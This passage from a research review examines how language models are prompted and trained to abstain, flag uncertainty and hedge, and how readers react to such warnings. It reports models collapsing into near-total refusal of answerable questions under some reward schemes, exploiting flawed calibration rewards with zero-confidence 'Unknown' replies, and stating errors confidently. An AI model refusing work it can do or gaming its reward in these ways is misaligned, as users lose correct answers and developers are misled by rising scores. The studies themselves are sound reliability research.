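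Using the gate and the instruction together takes about 22 model calls per question. Hintsanen suggests that this might be justified in medicine, law or finance but not in casual conversation. The case for making so many calls is weak so far, because the gate corrected only one more question than the instruction alone across all three models in the mixed test.

### Rare, recent and disputed facts

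The stated-penalty experiment is most relevant to niche topics, since most SimpleQA questions are obscure. But Kalai and colleagues did not sort the questions by how many documents contain each answer, so the experiment does not show whether the instruction works better or worse for rarer facts.

For emerging topics, stating a penalty could fail even if a model followed the rule perfectly. In the earlier visa example, a model that was 95% confident in the old fee would still give it under a penalty of nine, because that penalty requires only 90% confidence.

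A better instruction for such facts would depend on how likely the answer is to change, as well as on the model's confidence. The 2025 Model Spec lists rapidly changing circumstances as a source of uncertainty and includes suitable wording, "if my information is up to date". A model could add that phrase whenever it states a fact that is likely to change, such as a price, a law or the holder of an office, even when it has no doubt about its answer. Many of the flagged answers would be correct, however, because most prices and laws stay the same from one month to the next. A model with a search tool can avoid these unnecessary warnings by checking the current information, provided that the search finds the right page.

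Disputed questions need their own wording, because a threshold for answering makes sense only if a single answer can be right or wrong. "Answer only if you are 75% sure" doesn't tell a model how to answer whether homework helps young children, because the model could be certain that researchers disagree. The Spec's example about an unexplained takeover offers a more useful approach, which is to state what the evidence suggests and then say what remains unconfirmed.

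## Can models be trained to recognise what they do not know?

Prompting relies on a model's existing ability to recognise what it does not know. Training might improve that ability, but it requires examples of questions that the model cannot answer. Researchers cannot write these in advance, because one model may have learned a fact that another has not. Instead, they have the model answer a large set of questions, check the answers and train it on the results. Most of these methods reduce wrong answers, but they differ much more in how many correct answers they lose and how well they work on new subjects.

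### Labelling the gaps in a model's knowledge

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced an early supervised method that compares a model's answers with reference answers, sorts the questions into known and unknown, and fine-tunes the model to express doubt about the unknown ones. In the main version, the model still answers but adds whether it is sure of the answer as a whole. In a second version, it refuses instead. In tests on three older models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, models trained with the second version declined unanswerable questions very often, while ordinary fine-tuned models rarely did.

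The result depends on how questions are divided into known and unknown. For a later version of the method, *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question unknown only if all of them were wrong. A question that the model gets right once in 256 attempts therefore counts as known, even though any single answer to it will almost certainly be wrong.

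The labels also become outdated during training, because they describe the model as it was before training. Suppose a model cannot give the length of a river when researchers label the questions, but can halfway through training. The example still trains it to say that it doesn't know. Conversely, if training weakens the model's recall of a fact labelled as known, the example now rewards it for stating something it cannot support, much like the fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts described earlier.

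*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to refuse, using search queries from Natural Questions, with the same model prompted to abstain when uncertain. Compared with prompting, training reduced wrong answers from 55% to 18% of all questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 39% to 25%. On a set of multiple-choice questions it had not been trained on, the trained model declined 88%, and accuracy fell from 82% to 10%. Training had taught the model to refuse much more than it had taught it to recognise which questions it could answer.

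### From two rewards to three

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because the responses come from the current version of the model, the training signal adjusts as the model's knowledge changes.

Reinforcement training usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reasoning training with such rewards can make a model less willing to decline questions it cannot answer. Gao and colleagues found the same effect when they trained on factual questions. With prompting alone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B declined 32.5% of questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, answered 23.0% correctly and answered 44.5% incorrectly.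 After training, it declined none, answered 37.0% correctly and answered 63.0% incorrectly. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, its abstention rate fell from 5.8% to 0.1%.

*TruthRL* (2025) instead gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the average reward is the net score. To update the model, it takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for a group of responses to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The table shows this calculation for groups of eight.

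| Responses in the group | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 2 abstentions, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 correct, 2 abstentions, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 8 abstentions | – | 0 | – |

In the first group, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. An abstention earns 0, which is 1.73 standard deviations above the average. Under the ordinary reward, all eight responses would have earned 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. When most answers are correct, as in the third group, the same calculation discourages abstention.

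### How training can end in constant refusal

Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong every time. Gao and colleagues found that, among groups of responses that mixed abstentions with answers, those with no correct answer were the most common, and these all push the model towards abstaining. Once it abstains in every response to a question, the rewards are identical, as in the last row of the table, and learning stops. When Gao's team trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions in batches of 64, it soon abstained on every question.

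The model also learns to refuse questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, attribute this to the model using the same parameters to decide whether to answer each question. If answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones too.

Training normally includes a penalty meant to stop the model drifting too far from the original. Che and colleagues show that the effects of this penalty and of the rewards are both proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the probability of answering. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore receives almost no signal to start again. Meanwhile, its average reward rises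 from below zero to zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

They tested this on a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on 500 questions it could reliably get right. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions in a comparison run, the median stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones.

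A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but began answering again after more than 6,000. Collapse is not inevitable, however. Che and colleagues chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and had the model use its first word to choose whether to answer or refuse. They suggest that TruthRL and TIAR may have avoided collapse because their training questions were easier or came with helpful documents.

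### A repair in two stages

Gao and colleagues' fix, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether the model can answer the question. It treats a question as answerable if any response in the group is correct.

| Is any response in the group correct? | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No | – | +1 | −1 |

On their own, these rewards still made the model too cautious. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.0%, below the 38.7% it achieved with only a prompt. The researchers therefore added an earlier stage, in which half the questions use the ordinary reward and half use the new one. The ordinary reward lets the model improve its answers, because a group with no correct answer no longer pushes it to abstain. The other half keeps the model abstaining on some questions. When the first stage used only the ordinary reward, the model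 stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward and could not bring them back.

After the first stage, the model answered 50.6% of the questions correctly and 31.4% wrongly. The second stage, which applies the new rewards to every question, cut wrong answers to 16.7% but also reduced correct ones to 42.7%. The table compares the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. All the trained versions learned from Natural Questions, so the other columns show how well the training transfers. BioASQ contains biomedical questions. Each cell gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, in that order, and the model declined the remaining questions.

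| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 43.9 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 6.5 |
| Ordinary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 34.0 |
| Three rewards (TruthRL) | 34.9 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 |

The BioASQ result is the most encouraging for specialist subjects. Compared with the prompt, KARL gave 34 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and two more correct ones, although it had not been trained on biomedicine. Training with TruthRL's rewards gave 40 fewer wrong answers but also 17 fewer correct ones. Gao and colleagues did not sort the questions by how rare the facts are, so these specialist questions are not necessarily niche.

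KARL's advantage was less clear on Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 26.3% of Natural Questions correctly and 24.2% wrongly, for a net score (correct minus wrong) of about 2. The three-reward version scored higher, at about 7, because it declined 83% of the questions and answered 11.9% correctly and 5.1% wrongly. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first by a reliability score that penalises such frequent refusal.

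KARL can also encourage guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, a group of eight answers will include at least one correct answer 57% of the time. When it does, KARL penalises abstention as heavily as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another way to prevent collapse is to remove the option of refusing during training. The model answers every question and reports how confident it is, and a separate rule later hides answers below a chosen level. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models in this way with a method called RLCR:

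reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

A model can be trained with a reward equal to its answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the squared difference between that value and its stated confidence, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. The squared difference is the Brier score, long used to assess weather forecasts. A model earns the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of being right.

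Both parts of the formula are necessary. If p is the chance of being right and the model reports it honestly, the squared term alone gives an average reward of −p(1 − p). This is highest, at zero, when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and a model can easily give an answer that is certain to be wrong. With the reward for correctness added, the average becomes p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average. Doubling the squared term brings part of the problem back, as the table shows.

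| Chance of being right | Squared term only | Correctness minus squared term (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice the squared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

With only the squared term, a model that could answer a question correctly 60% of the time would get a higher reward for giving a nonsense answer with zero confidence. With the doubled term, a nonsense answer with zero confidence would get a higher reward on any question the model would answer correctly less than half the time.

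Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn to exploit such rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 separately on several datasets, including DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, and a modified version of HotpotQA. In HotpotQA, the model answers by combining information from supplied documents, and the researchers modified it by removing two documents at random. The table gives accuracy after training on each dataset.

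| Reward | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easiest questions | Modified HotpotQA, hardest questions | DeepMath, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| Squared term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared term | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus squared term (RLCR) | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% |

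Models trained on the flawed rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 to questions that they could otherwise have answered. These replies are honest enough, but they are a practical version of Kalai and colleagues' perfectly calibrated model that is always wrong. The doubled term did the most harm on harder questions, as expected from the mathematics, and little on ordinary HotpotQA. A developer who tested only on that dataset would have missed the fault.

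Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than RLCR does, because p² hardly rises when p is near zero, so the model gains little by improving on the hardest questions. When they doubled the weight, their smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. These figures come from the same kind of mixture that had made the model refuse everything. However, they measured confidence with a small classifier that read the model's internal activity, so the experiment does not show that the model can state its confidence accurately in words.

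### Training a model to meet a requested accuracy

Different uses call for different levels of caution, but developers would rather not train a separate model for each. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to follow a target stated in its prompt. If the user asks for 90%, at least 90% of the answers the model gives should be right. The penalty for a wrong answer that corresponds to a 90% target is nine points.

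An earlier attempt failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the target. He and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has one wrong answer and seven abstentions. With a penalty of one point, the wrong answer's adjustment is −2.65. With a penalty of nine, the average and the standard deviation grow in proportion, so the adjustment is still −2.65 and the model never learns that the mistake is worse under the larger penalty. Che and colleagues found the same flaw independently. In a model that rarely answers, every penalty has the effect of a penalty of one, so training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

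RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. High targets then produce penalties large enough to destabilise training, so the method gradually scales down the rewards for high targets. By the end, with a target of p, a correct answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p. For a 90% target, these are 0.1 and 0.9, so the penalty is still nine times the reward.

Two Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics problems and a modified version of HotpotQA. Across eight tests, raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

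Two of the tests, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified (a version of SimpleQA), contain hard factual questions that the models must answer from memory. The table gives results for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. The shortfall is the average amount, in percentage points, by which the accuracy of its answers fell short of targets from 0% to 90%. The score adds 1 − p for each correct answer and subtracts p for each wrong one, so a model that always abstained would score zero.

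| Test and measure | Ordinary reward | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Accuracy when it must answer | 68.9% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| Shortfall | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.258 |
| **AA-Omniscience** | | | |
| Accuracy when it must answer | 18.2% | 19.1% | 20.0% |
| Shortfall | 26.5 | 27.0 | 20.9 |
| Score | −0.198 | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| **SimpleQA Verified** | | | |
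| Accuracy when it must answer | 9.4% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Shortfall | 37.2 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| Score | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |

RLEC worked well on HotpotQA, which resembles its training data, but poorly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, its shortfall was 37 points, compared with about 38 expected for a model that was right 8.3% of the time and ignored the target. It scored better than the other methods because it answered fewer questions, but it was hardly any better at picking the ones it could answer. It did somewhat better on AA-Omniscience, where ignoring the target would give a shortfall of about 28 points, but even there, always abstaining would have scored slightly higher.

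He et al. suggest that a confidence target helps less on questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Niche topics are full of such questions, and abstention matters most on them. The confidence stated by RLCR models transferred no better. On SimpleQA Verified, the larger RLCR model scored no higher than the one trained only for correctness, although the smaller RLCR model did improve.

### Training a separate checker

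One model can be used to screen another's answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions to predict whether the original model's answers were right. In one test, the system showed an answer only if its predicted chance of being right was above 65%. In another, the threshold was 85%.

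The researchers compared this checker with asking the untrained model to judge its own answers and correcting its estimates for overconfidence. Averaged over the two thresholds, the checker raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. They also trained the answering model itself with four kinds of reinforcement learning, but the differences between the four varied from run to run, so they were inconclusive.

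The checker did not transfer well to Natural Questions, where it let through answers to only 9.5% of questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Always abstaining would have scored slightly better at the thresholds used.

Grading mistakes may explain part of this. The grader required an exact match with a reference answer, and when the researchers reviewed 62 answers marked wrong across both datasets, they judged 40 of them correct. They did not choose the sample to be representative, so the overall rate of grading mistakes is unknown. Even after these labels were corrected, the checker's estimated score on Natural Questions was just below zero. During training, a grader that rejects correct answers also teaches a model to doubt things it knows.

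### Abstaining when documents or searches fail

Models that use retrieval may also need to abstain because the documents may not contain the answer. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models five Wikipedia passages with each question. It penalises a wrong answer more heavily if the model gave its words a high probability. The reward for abstaining depends on how often the model's other responses to the question were right. An abstention earns 0.49 if there are six wrong answers and no correct ones, loses 0.49 if there are six correct answers, and earns zero if every response abstains.

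The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the published scores. The trained versions all used the same passages.

| Method | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, wrong | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5% | 36.6% | 20.0% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 49.5% | 50.5% | 38.4% | 61.4% |
| R-Tuning | 22.3% | 14.0% | 19.3% | 18.2% |
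| Three rewards (TruthRL) | 33.7% | 19.4% | 24.5% | 22.7% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 20.7% | 15.5% |

CalibraRL made about seven fewer errors per 100 questions on each dataset than the three-reward method, but it also gave seven fewer correct answers on Natural Questions and four fewer on HotpotQA. Averaged over these datasets and TriviaQA, the two methods' net scores were almost identical (21.8 and 21.9), so CalibraRL made this model more cautious but no better at recognising which questions it could answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL had the higher average net score, 20.9 against 15.4.

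Transfer between datasets was mixed. After training on TriviaQA, Llama had a net score of 9.7 on Natural Questions and −1.4 on HotpotQA, compared with 14.4 and 5.1 after training on the same dataset it was tested on.

A model that runs its own searches is even more prone to refusing, because a refusal takes far less work than several rounds of search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that require several facts. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led the model to refuse 99.9% of the questions and get none right.

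Two changes helped. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching, so that it had a reasonable chance of finding answers. They then set each question's reward for abstaining according to how often an earlier version of the model had answered it correctly. A setting called "courage" lowers this reward. For a question with a 30% success rate, the reward would start at 0.70 without the setting and at 0.21 with their preferred value. It falls further whenever the model abstains more often than expected.

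With this method, correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9%. The model avoided about seven errors for each correct answer it lost, a better ratio than most of the other methods achieved. But the test questions came from the same three collections as the training questions, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on other subjects.

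Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reward based on past success encourages models to refuse more questions about minority cultures and less widely used languages, because models usually perform worse on them. Net scores do not show the harm to people who ask about these subjects, who may keep being told that there is not enough information even when a longer search would have found the answer.

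### Out-of-date and controversial questions

Pan and colleagues tested a wider range of reasons for abstaining than the other studies did, including out-of-date information and controversy. Their method, TIAR, keeps TruthRL's three rewards, then adjusts the push towards abstention by adding 1 − 2r, where r is the share of the model's attempted answers to a question that are right. The adjustment is +0.67 when one attempted answer in six is right and −0.67 when five in six are right.

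Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 656 questions and tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that mix questions a model should answer with ones it should decline. The main measure, abstention F1, is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. On FreshQA, which tests for outdated information, TIAR scored 74.5 and the plain three-reward method 74.7. On controversial questions, TIAR scored 76.2 and the plain method 74.8. TIAR did better on 17 of the 31 datasets.

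These differences are small for a single training run, especially since the automatic grader agreed with people only 82% of the time. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it does not show how much either method helped.

A smaller comparison suggests that specific training can affect how models handle outdated information. TIAR declined to answer 71% of the FreshQA questions that called for abstention, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini 3, both since replaced by newer models. But TIAR's accuracy was 52%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Gemini 3, so some of its abstentions may reflect its more limited knowledge.

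The results for controversial questions are harder to interpret, because the test gives a model credit for declining to answer. Gemini 3 scored a perfect F1 on these questions. A reward with only three outcomes has no separate value for an answer that describes the disagreement.

All these methods have the same weakness on outdated facts as training that checks claims against old reference texts. If the reference answer gives the old visa fee from the earlier example, the methods reward the model for stating that fee instead of abstaining.

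## Do warnings mark the right claims, and do readers heed them?

When a model flags a doubtful claim instead of abstaining, readers can decide how far to rely on it. This helps only if flagged claims are wrong more often than unflagged ones and readers treat the two differently.

### What makes a flag informative

Suppose a model writes an answer about a rare disease, and 20 of its 100 claims are false. A reader has time to check 30 claims and starts with any that carry a warning. The table compares three ways of placing the warnings. In the last row, the model flags the 30 claims it is least confident about, and 15 of them are false.

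| Where the warnings go | Flagged claims that are false | Unflagged claims that are false | Errors found by checking 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every claim | 20 of 100 (20%) | – | 6, on average |
| On 30 claims at random | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 6 |
| On the 30 weakest claims | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 70 (7%) | 15 |

A warning on every claim is no better than warnings placed at random, because neither helps the reader choose what to check. Deleting the 30 weakest claims would remove the same 15 errors the reader finds in the last row, but it would also remove 15 true claims.

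A model could also mark all 100 claims as "80% likely" and be perfectly calibrated, but its flags would be just as useless. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the missing property discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In the example, warning on every claim or at random scores 0.5, and warning on the weakest claims scores 0.78.

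### Do models have a usable signal?

A model can produce a confidence score by assessing its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model proposed an answer, then judged whether it was true, and the probability it gave to the word "True" served as its confidence. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, and they judged an answer better after seeing several of their other attempts at the question. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

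Another approach, like the consistency check described earlier, looks for agreement among repeated answers. Comparing the words alone would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings. They sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other. They then calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread across the groups:

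semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the formula adds up the results for all groups. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.50 if they split eight to two, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and G12D on the next.

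They tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, search queries and math word problems. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.698 |
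| Entropy of the wording, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

Self-assessment seemed to improve with model size, so it may work better in today's much larger models. The classifier performed worse when its training questions differed from the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage on new subjects.

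Most of these tests used single-sentence answers. To test longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and labelled 150 claims by hand as true or false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers used the average entropy as the claim's uncertainty score. These scores identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. When the researchers used the scores to reject doubtful claims, however, the method performed better only until they had rejected about a fifth of the claims. The sample is small, but the study is among the more relevant evidence on niche topics because it tests individual claims about little-covered people.

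Grouping answers by meaning also causes mistakes. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The result can also depend on the order in which the method compares answers (Li and Du, 2026, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*). Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups and report more stable estimates, but only for short answers.

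A more serious weakness of semantic entropy, shared with the consistency check, is that it misses errors a model repeats every time. A model may give a common misconception or the old visa fee in ten answers out of ten, which makes the entropy zero. Having the model search the web only when it is unsure would not help, because its consistent answer about the fee would not trigger a search. A model that always presents the same side of a contested topic would also look certain. The signal therefore suits niche topics, where invented details tend to vary, better than emerging or contested ones.

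Even where the signal works, it is far from perfect. Yona, Geva and Matias reviewed published results and found that AUROC for realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

In a simulation of abstention, a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71 would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 of every 75, to reduce its errors to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Some current models may do better. With the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two-thirds of its wrong answers and lost only about a seventh of its right ones.

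Researchers disagree about how much the signal can improve. Yona, Geva and Matias suspect that models often lack the information needed to tell their errors from their knowledge. They cite an experiment in which training models to confess to deliberately breaking safety rules did not make them confess to hallucinations. Others argue that models represent the truth internally and that researchers need better ways to read it. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built from models' internal components gives this view some support, but it recognises unanswerable questions, which is a different task from spotting a wrong answer.

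### Does the wording match the signal?

A model can have a useful signal of its uncertainty and still sound equally sure of everything. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that fixing this is more achievable than eliminating errors, because the wording only has to match the model's own confidence. They propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations, so a wrong date introduced with "I think" would not count. Since a model could then eliminate hallucinations by hedging every sentence, they also require each hedge to reflect the model's confidence in that particular claim.

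An earlier paper, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a way to measure the match. Each claim gets two scores from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is how likely the claim sounds to a reader who has only the wording to go on. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict the claim. The faithfulness of a response is:

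faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence

For example, a response might state flatly that Barack Obama is a politician and add, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." If the first claim scores 1 for both decisiveness and confidence, and the second scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 0.9 for confidence, the gaps are 0 and 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, so the response scores 0.8. It loses marks because it hedges on a date that the model gives almost every time.

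Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models from Google and OpenAI on short questions from Natural Questions and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, although even the most confident averaged only about 0.8 confidence on PopQA. The table shows how the prompts affected the largest model from each company. The scores weight every confidence level equally so that models with different confidence levels can be compared.

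| Prompt | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions | GPT-4, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Be less specific if unsure | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hedge precisely if unsure | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if unsure, with examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The researchers use 0.5 as a baseline because a model that always sounds certain would score 0.5. But a model that sounded 50% sure of every claim would score 0.75, higher than every result in the table, because its wording would be off by 0.25 on average. Its hedges wouldn't show readers which claims to doubt, so a higher score can come from hedging more without hedging in better places. Even in two of the best runs, decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence, so the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated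 inconsistent ones without hedging.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested 16 models on ten datasets, including science, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Ordinary requests to express uncertainty again helped only slightly. Methods that train or adjust a model's confidence to match its accuracy could make the wording less faithful. In the same study, one model wrote instructions asking another to reflect on how sure it was and include that in its answer. Used as system prompts, these instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

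Human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. *MetaFaith* describes the comparison answers in two different ways, as the models' original answers and as answers to a simple request for uncertainty. It scores each response with the same formula, so part of the improvement may come from more hedging overall.

The results also depend on how well another model can judge decisiveness. On 300 hedged short answers, the *MetaFaith* judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of the same hedging phrases, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 scoring method, so the earlier figures are less certain than they look. On 800 texts of various lengths, the newer judge's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings.

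The formula can handle an answer with many claims, but most of the *MetaFaith* datasets consist of short or multiple-choice questions. Both papers also compare wording with the model's consistency instead of with the facts. A model that would state the same outdated fee with complete confidence every time therefore gets the top score for faithfulness.

Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. They also warn that a model might learn a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, instead of drawing on its own confidence. Such a rule would still give readers some information on niche topics, since models are wrong more often about obscure subjects, but it would not help readers choose between two claims about the same obscure person.

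A useful hedge also gives the reason the model is unsure, which a single confidence score cannot do. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant" can clarify an ambiguous question, and one who reads "I do not recall" can look the answer up.

### How readers respond

Warnings on the right claims help only if readers heed them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect each model's confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.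 Readers can therefore make use of warnings that are informative.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The true effects of the two wordings could still be similar, so the experiment doesn't prove that first-person wording works better. Because the researchers controlled what the search engine said, the experiment also doesn't show whether real models express doubt in the right places, only how readers react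 to it.

General warnings are easier to provide because they don't require a confidence signal. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people answers that were genuine, slightly false or grossly false, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning helped people detect false answers without significantly reducing their belief in genuine ones. It didn't indicate which answers were false, so the improvement must have come from people reading more critically. Even so, they rated slightly false answers as more truthful than grossly false ones. A wrong date in an account of an unfamiliar village would probably be even harder to spot.

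In another experiment, with 508 people, a chatbot gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and some people saw a disclaimer that its training data were uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. This is compatible with the previous result, since a warning may help people catch errors without changing their overall opinion of a source.

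A chatbot's tone can work against its warnings. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people were less suspicious of a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers suggest that giving users ways to verify answers may restore some scepticism.

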